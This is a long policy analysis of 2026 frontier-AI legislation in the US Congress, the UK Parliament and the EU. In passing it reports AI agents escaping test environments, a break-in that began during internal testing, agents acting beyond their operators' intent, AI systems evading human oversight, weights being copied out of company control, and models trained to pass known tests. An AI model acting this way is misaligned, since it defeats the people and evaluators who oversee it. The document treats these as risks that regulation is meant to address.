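On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders setting out what they considered the minimum for a federal law. They called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, examination of models before companies used them internally and before release, and freedom for states to go further.

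The reported draft might have satisfied them on standards, depending on who wrote the standards, but it clearly would not have satisfied them on state laws. Cruz said a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". There was no obvious compromise, although a temporary limit on state laws, lasting a few years, might have been one.

### How the talks ran out of time

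The bill stalled despite some support from Thune and Cruz, who between them controlled the Senate floor and the committee that would handle it, partly because little time was left on the calendar. Cruz had cancelled a mark-up planned before the August recess to focus on child safety. When Congress came back, the House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut".

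Neither party had a settled position that its negotiators could bargain from. Touchberry (2026) reports in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members disagreed widely within each party. Because AI affects national security, employment, energy and consumer protection, it also falls under many committees, which rarely work together.

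The election may have made both parties less willing to compromise. Democrats who expected to win control of the Senate could hope for a bill in January that left state laws alone. Republicans had little reason to rush a bill that the president might veto.

On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and told the reporters, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Any mark-up would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

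### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

That day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get around the problem by asking the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board. The bill would require developers to provide access to a model 45 days before releasing it and to report incidents within 30 days or 72 hours, depending on the incident. Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request.

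Senators often make such requests knowing somebody will refuse, because the refusal puts an opponent on record. Cruz also had an ordinary procedural reason to object, because consent would have sent a complicated bill to the House without a mark-up or a recorded vote. Still, he had just said he wanted to move forward and had no agreed bill of his own, while Warner had at least offered a text that people could read and try to amend.

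The September bill built on one Warner had introduced in July. That bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could use a secure test-bed to find out what a new model might do to their systems before its public release.

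S. 5061 covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. A new AI Risk Board would determine which abilities count. There is no compute threshold, so a capable model could not escape coverage by falling below one. But the bill allows 90 days to set up the board and sets no later start date for the duty to provide access, so in the first months a developer would have to guess whether its model was covered.

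The fine could also keep growing after a developer gave the NSA access to its model. A developer that releases a model without giving the agency access owes at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the agency's security guidance, but the bill calls that guidance voluntary and sets no deadline for issuing it. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide access, which reduces the problem but doesn't fix it. Errors like this are a good reason to send a bill through committee.

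The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the July bill requires access but not approval. A developer could release a model even if the NSA found a serious danger in it, much as under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The July bill also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

The 21 days in the July bill might have been a small burden for companies that already cooperate with the government, because Trump's Executive Order 14409 lets developers volunteer a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release. The 45 days in the September bill would have been a real delay for companies that release new models every few months. But testers would have had more than twice as long to find dangerous behaviour as under the July bill.

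### The White House accord

While the Senate failed to agree, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, and that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to do the same without changing the legal definition. Despite its title, the accord is a set of voluntary commitments about AI in general and does not address banning superintelligence in the sense Sanders meant.

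On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have to start with each company's existing rules.

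The accord's main advantage is speed. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The SAFE AI Act may not pass, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it did. If all six companies keep their word, they will have outside auditors within about three months of signing.

But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment as soon as an auditor wants to delay a release. The accord also gives senators who dislike regulation a reason to wait and see whether it works. That may be its largest effect on legislation, although the talks had stalled before anyone could use it to justify waiting.

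### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell of Washington was the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee but had no part in negotiating Thune's bill. On 7 October she published her own six-point framework. It had no legislative text but was likely to matter if Democrats won the Senate and she became the committee's chair again.

Her framework would have NIST, the federal measurement agency, write and update safety standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would publish their models' risks and report safety incidents. The standards would cover open-source models too.

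Unlike Cruz, Cantwell directly addressed the summer's events. Her standards would cover loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments". Systems that could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would get closer review, and developers would have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement". A later bill would have to define "unsafe", because developers already use AI for much of their research.

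A committee aide also suggested a way to settle the dispute over testing. Government experts might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, since that takes national security knowledge. Outside testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division is sensible and would give both Klobuchar and Cruz part of what they wanted. It would not settle who pays the outside testers, or who decides when government and private tests give conflicting results.

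Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have put NIST's AI centre into law and had it write voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted binding standards. Her aide said she would work out the penalties, which might be civil or criminal, with colleagues. This postponed the hardest political question, since Republicans who could accept standards might oppose prosecutions.

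### A committee for AI

The failure of the talks strengthened an argument that Congress was badly organised to deal with AI. In September, after Coxon resigned, the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego had written to Thune and Schumer to ask for a select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. A select committee is a panel that the Senate creates for a particular subject. Gallego wanted one with members and leaders from both parties, the power to issue subpoenas, and a duty to recommend legislation. He wrote that Congress did not have to settle the experts' disagreements about timelines and probabilities before acting. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on 29 September.

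After the Democrats won both chambers in November, the idea became part of the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Schumer. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men on 19 November, saying that the next leader should have a plan for AI regulation on the first day. He suggested a select committee to help the Senate keep pace and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trusted, an argument unlikely to attract Republicans.

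Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of senators and House members. He also promised to advance bipartisan bills requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and making developers liable for the risks they created, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Existing committees would keep a large role in oversight. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

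The atomic energy committee is a better precedent than most because it could send bills to both chambers. A panel that can only hold hearings and write recommendations would add to the large amount of advice Congress already has. But the committee also came to promote the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A small group of AI specialists could likewise start promoting the AI industry, especially if they depended on the companies for information. Existing committee chairs also have reason to resist a new committee with real power, since it would take some of theirs. A new panel would also take months to appoint and staff, so letting the Commerce Committee finish the work it has begun may be a faster way to pass a law.

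Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy were more concerned about secrecy. They had objected in 2023 when Schumer, then majority leader, held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, and in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) they call this a consequential mistake. The senators' briefings of September 2026 were private too. Some secrecy is unavoidable when officials discuss how to make weapons, and senators may ask more basic questions without cameras present. Neither reason applies to a dispute over who should test models or whether states can pass laws, and the public had almost no way to follow that dispute because the negotiators never published their draft.

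### After the election

The lame-duck session Cruz had mentioned had produced no frontier safety law by early December. Senate Democrats were instead debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In the House, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill switch bill. A caucus is an informal group with no power over bills, but this one could help supporters in both parties agree on a bill before introducing it.

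Democrats will control the committees from 3 January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas without the president's signature or Republican votes. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify in September, and a subpoena would be harder to refuse. But AI safety will have to compete for the investigators' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists plans to examine data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has also promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

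Passing a law will be harder. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was leaving the House, doubted that either party would pass a law. He argued that AI companies fund politicians and help write the rules that apply to them, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". Amodei expected the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation" and said he would argue for strong guardrails at the state and federal levels.

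## The UK Parliament and the Artificial Superintelligence Bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK. Alex Sobel, a backbencher from the governing Labour Party, introduced it in September 2026, and ministers refused to support it. The main obstacle is that a British government can block a bill it dislikes by giving it no parliamentary time, so it rarely has to vote one down. Sobel and his allies have had more success in getting ministers to discuss the danger. By the end of November, the prime minister was telling MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI.

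### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, according to Rough. Ministers write this speech for the monarch to read, setting out the laws they plan for the coming session.

No such bill followed. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. By July 2026 the government was offering the Lords something much vaguer, saying "We will legislate where we need to" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

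Ministers say they prefer "context-specific" regulation, which leaves most AI to the existing regulators of each field. IBM gave the US Senate similar advice in 2023. This approach makes sense for a diagnostic tool, because a medical regulator understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, but it does little about a dangerous model that is still in a laboratory and has no users. In May 2026 an MP asked the AI minister how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments, given scientists' warnings of existential risk. According to Westminster Brief, the minister pointed to rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, neither of which has much to do with existential risk.

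The incidents of summer 2026 made this position harder to defend. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the Hugging Face break-in. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

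Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. He also cited the institute's finding that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The government's response included a new team for incidents involving AI agents. According to Rough, Computer Weekly likened the team to first responders. The team could limit the damage from incidents it knew about, but its creation does not oblige developers to report them.

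### ControlAI's campaign

The nonprofit ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Epoch Times that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. The group therefore asks individual legislators to declare publicly that superintelligence threatens national security and that the most powerful AI needs binding rules. It then helps supporters use the procedures open to them.

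More than 100 legislators had signed up by December 2025, according to California Insider, including Viscount Camrose, a Conservative and former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary. By July 2026 the number was over 125, according to Sobel, who is one of them. That is still a small share of Parliament, since the Commons alone has 650 members and some of the supporters sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. But few campaigns on AI have attracted senior politicians from both main parties.

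Several of the campaign's early successes were in the Lords, where members can secure short debates that a minister must answer. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He opened by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

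In the Commons, Sobel worked with the group on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Unlike an order under the American kill switch bill, such an order could stop even a stolen or freely downloaded copy of a model, if the copy was running in a data centre that was shut down. It might also cut off a hospital or bank that used the same computers.

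ControlAI's largest project was a complete bill. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Such help is valuable to backbenchers, who have no government lawyers to draft for them, but a bill from one campaign group is also likely to reflect that group's view of the risk.

### What Sobel's bill would ban

Sobel presented the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech asking for permission to introduce a bill. He told MPs that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that building it in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* lists the Commons decision as "Leave for Bill: Artificial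 Superintelligence". Leave is permission to introduce a bill and does not mean that the House agrees with it.

An MP can introduce a bill this way without publishing its full text, so the best guide to what Sobel wants is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind his proposal. It defines superintelligence by its power over the state, without mentioning how intelligent a system is. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

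This avoids having to compare a model with people across a long list of mental tasks, which is one of the problems with the American Sanders–Casar bill. But a specialised hacking system that could evade the police and shut down the electricity grid might meet the definition even if it could do nothing else. The test also depends on how capable the authorities are, so a system could come to meet the definition because the government had cut the police's cybercrime budget.

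The draft would try to stop development long before anyone built such a system, by controlling three kinds of "precursor":

- resources, meaning computing power and any other essential inputs that ministers add;
- skills, which are the abilities to hack, manipulate people into causing harm, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology, all with little human direction;
- accelerants, mainly the automation of AI research.

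The draft bill would make it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. Helping to develop it would also be an offence, and this includes work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Suppose a start-up trains an agent to run an online shop without supervision, and the agent gets much better at earning money that it can spend on services. On a literal reading, the start-up would have committed the offence by improving the agent's "financial resource acquisition capability". Intending to produce benefits would be no defence.

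Individuals could go to prison for life, a harsher maximum than in the Sanders–Casar bill. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware involved, and normally order their destruction. The offences would also apply to the government, so the armed forces could not build a superintelligence.

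A prosecutor would probably ignore the online shop, but a company deciding whether to hire engineers in Britain might not want to rely on prosecutors' discretion when the penalty is so severe. The drafters could fix this by requiring proof that an improvement brought the system meaningfully closer to overpowering the authorities.

### New powers for ministers

ControlAI's draft would give most of its powers to the Home Secretary. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one uses and, where known, for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering. This would help the government find large training runs without inspecting every laboratory.

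The Home Secretary would also have to prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution would reduce the risk and why the rules went no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review that explanation at least every six months.

Under the draft bill, inspectors could enter business premises, test AI systems without letting the developer watch, and stop the developer from keeping details of the tests. Keeping the tests secret is one of the draft's best ideas, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them, which makes later results unreliable.

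The Home Secretary could order a company to suspend work if the company had broken the law or seemed likely to, and the work risked contributing to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction, even to a company that had done nothing wrong, but would need to believe that one of the company's systems had a precursor skill at or near a level that threatened UK security. Emergency directions would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew them after explaining the reasons to Parliament. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension. It also creates no special right of appeal against either order, so a company would probably have to ask a court to review whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully.

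The draft would apply only to work done at least in substantial part in the UK. A company could escape it by moving its researchers abroad, and a superintelligence built elsewhere would be no less dangerous to Britain. For this reason the draft would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year. That duty might matter more than the domestic offences, although a UK law cannot make other countries agree to a ban.

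The bill's text needs more work. It would come into force three months after becoming law, but ministers would have six months to set up protections for whistleblowers and for people who reported their own mistakes. Researchers could therefore face life imprisonment before they had a safe way to report an accident. The provision setting the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to the wrong subsection. The controls on precursor skills would take effect only after ministers named those skills in regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so, so a government that disliked the law could delay much of it after Parliament had passed it.

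### The letter to Burnham

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed the letter, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement.

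The government had already refused to support the bill, which it said was not the right approach, but it left room for narrower measures on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). On the day of the letter, one of the signatories, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, asked the government in a written question what it was discussing with other countries about superintelligence. The government replied on 28 September, restating its policy of regulating most AI "at the point of use" and describing the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It did not say that it was seeking a treaty.

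Regulating AI at the point of use only weakly addresses the signatories' concern. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test, and a superintelligence might likewise escape its developer before anyone tried to sell it.

A better argument, which a minister made in the Lords in February, is that the government wants to avoid "stifling innovation" and keep the country competitive (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026)). ControlAI's draft could cover ordinary commercial work, but that is a reason to narrow the draft and does not justify having no binding rules for frontier developers. Labour had promised such rules before anyone proposed this ban.

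### The human rights committee

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. On 14 September, six days after Sobel introduced his bill, the committee called for a law on AI in general. It had taken evidence from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Narayan and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about superintelligence.

The committee found that existing laws apply mainly when somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users and not designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that poses unacceptable risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the main remedies:

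- Developers and suppliers, as well as users, should have to check for and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights.
- Systems with a high risk of causing such harm should need approval in advance.
- Some uses should be illegal, possibly including subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data.
- One independent body should oversee AI, with power to punish wrongdoing.

Much of this concerns harms such as unfair automated decisions, invasions of privacy and discrimination. The bans the report suggests would do nothing about loss of control, but requiring approval in advance could address some catastrophic risks. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, so a law based on the report might require a licence for some frontier models, depending on how Parliament defines high risk. Such a requirement would be stricter than the laws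 of California, New York or Illinois.

The report may be more useful to supporters of regulation than Sobel's own bill. Members of both Houses took part in the inquiry, and a legislator can accept its findings without believing that superintelligence is possible. The government also has to respond to the report's recommendations, though it does not have to accept any of them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations and reports that ministers had two months to reply, until mid-November.

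### What happened on 13 November

Sobel's bill was due to have its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. It is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for second reading in the Commons that day. An MP can postpone a bill, but Sobel does not seem to have explained publicly why his is not listed.

A place on the list would probably not have helped him. MPs take the bills in order, and there is usually time to debate only the first few. Priority generally goes to MPs who win a place in a ballot at the start of the session, and Ten Minute Rule bills don't get it. Parallel Parliament says bills that aren't high on the list are unlikely to progress unless everyone consents.

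When time runs out, an official reads the titles of the remaining bills, and any MP can stop one by shouting "Object". MPs did this to the Bank of England (Inflation Targets) Bill in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 11th July 2025*, 2025), and the official record does not name those who shouted. The government can therefore block a bill like Sobel's without making a speech or giving a reason. In November 2026, a bill with the same title as the Bank of England bill was tenth on a list of 22, of which 13 belonged to one Conservative MP.

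Sobel presumably knew this. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often introduce such bills to raise awareness. By that standard his bill did reasonably well, since it gave the letter's signatories something specific to support and forced the government to state a position.

### Debates and questions

Backbenchers also have some debating time, allocated by a committee of MPs rather than the government. Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, secured a debate on the risks of advanced AI. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that it was due on the evening of 26 October, but it was moved to 19 November.

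Davies (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake mainly demanded binding regulation of the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called runaway machine intelligence. He also wanted the government to lead international talks through its G20 presidency, because these systems are not confined by national borders. In a statement before the debate, he cited AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems. He also mentioned a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic, apparently Jacob Coxon.

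Lake's office could fairly call this the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber. MPs had discussed AI safety on 10 December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, a second debating room. That discussion ranged widely, and one MP raised chatbots that advised people with eating disorders on losing more weight, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). A debate specifically about advanced AI makes it harder for a minister to spend the whole reply on chatbots. But backbench debates do not change the law, and the government can ignore any motion MPs pass at the end of one.

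In October, the Labour peer Lord Nagaraju asked whether the House of Lords would trial a regular slot for questions on AI, because the technology was developing so fast. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied on 14 October that the committee responsible for procedure had no plans to do so but remained open to other proposals. In the answer, which UK Parliament published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that peers could already use topical, urgent and written questions, and that the government made regular statements.

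His answer was reasonable, since peers already had opportunities to raise the subject and had debated it twice in January alone. A fixed slot would have had the modest benefit of making ministers report on AI even in quiet months. The larger problem would have remained, because a minister can answer any number of questions without changing the policy.

### Burnham's four principles

The clearest change in the government's position came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a committee of MPs. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, asked him about companies using AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to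 the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

He then set out four principles, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published:

- People must be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong, and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check developers' work, possibly from inside their laboratories.
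- Governments should aim to get the most benefit from AI while reducing its risks.

Burnham called this the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and said he would continue it during the G20 presidency. The second and third principles go well beyond regulation at the point of use because they concern what happens inside the companies that build the models.

It is hard to tell how much Parliament contributed to this. Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, other leaders and his conversations with AI companies, including Anthropic, and he did not present the principles as a response to Sobel's bill. But Sobel had called in July for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency, and the September letter had asked for the same. Byrne said the principles echoed a report on AI safety that his committee had published two weeks earlier. At the least, backbenchers' work meant that a prime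 minister who wanted to act could expect support from several parties.

The principles do not bind any company. To make incident reports or independent checks compulsory, the government would need to use its existing powers, if they extend that far, or introduce the kind of bill Labour promised in 2024. Burnham, unlike Sobel, could give such a bill parliamentary time.

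## Rules for the most powerful models in the European Union and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea have binding laws that cover powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break these rules and to have a model taken off the European market. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a similar duty, but its threshold for covering a model is ten times as high as the EU's and its maximum fine is about $20,000. Legislators in both places wrote a few broad duties and left most of the detail to others.

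### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. For example, it treated software that screened job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. IBM recommended much the same approach to the US Senate two years later. Classifying AI by use works badly for general-purpose models because they have no single use.

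National governments, which pass EU laws jointly with the European Parliament, were the first EU lawmakers to try to cover general-purpose AI systems. Their position of December 2022 would have applied some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones and left the Commission to settle the details later. They adopted it a week after ChatGPT's release, so they had done most of the work before the public took much notice of such systems.

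The Parliament went further in June 2023, when it adopted its own position by 499 votes to 28. It would have required developers of what it called foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database. These duties would have applied to foundation models of any size.

In the final negotiations, the two sides considered a tiered scheme with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in a November 2023 paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, and both governments feared that strict rules would hold European companies back. A tier based on computing power would mainly have affected larger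 American companies, but European developers presumably hoped to build models that would fall within it.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. It required developers of all general-purpose models to meet documentation and copyright rules, but imposed safety duties only on developers of models with "systemic risk". As a concession to the three governments, companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

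The EU added its main rules on catastrophic risk in the last stage of a legislative process that had begun with a different aim. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not examined a systemic-risk tier, because the Commission's proposal did not contain one.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

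A presumption is more flexible than the fixed thresholds in most American bills. A company whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of these articles, lists criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria partly answer the objection that developers can build dangerous models with less computation. But the Commission would first have to learn that such a model existed, and then gather enough evidence to justify designating it.

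A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The Commission lists Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who have both testified to the US Senate, among the panel's members.

The law defines systemic risk broadly, to include serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives damage to democratic processes as an example. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so officials can act on a danger that would fall below California's thresholds. However, companies have less idea in advance of which risks count.

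### The four safety duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of systemic-risk models to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

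Loss of control and weapons are mentioned in recital 110, part of the preamble, but not in any of these articles. The recital refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", to models that lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. A company could therefore accept that loss of control is a systemic risk and still dispute what Article 55 requires it to do.

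### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, answers much of that question. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The work took nine months, according to the chairs' statement on the safety chapter.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the definition in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this does not cover minor failures to follow instructions, such as a chatbot exceeding a word limit.

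A signatory first works out how its model could cause each kind of harm. It tests the model, estimates the risk, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. It commits to go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release. Outside evaluators must also examine the model, unless the signatory can show that it could not find anyone qualified or that the model resembles one already found safe.

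The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's copying of its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

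The Code's main weakness is that each signatory chooses how much risk it will accept. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois share this weakness because they also rely on frameworks that companies write themselves. But European officials see a company's full reasoning and can object to it, while California must mostly judge a company by what it publishes.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The Commission published its first full list of signatories in August 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

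A company that refuses to follow the Code of Practice is still subject to the AI Act and must show in some other way that it complies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. This could be harder, because the company has to persuade officials that its own method is good enough.

### The Commission's powers

The safety duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then require changes. In a serious case, the office can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

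The EU's fines are far larger than those in the US state laws. A company can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. Companies can also be penalized for giving incomplete information or refusing to make required changes.

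The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives officials strong inspection powers. They can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. They can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and more. They can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, a safeguard much like the secret testing in ControlAI's British draft.

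The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and must consider whether those experts had a contract with any developer in the previous twelve months. The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress, by contrast, would let a very large developer choose and pay its own verifier.

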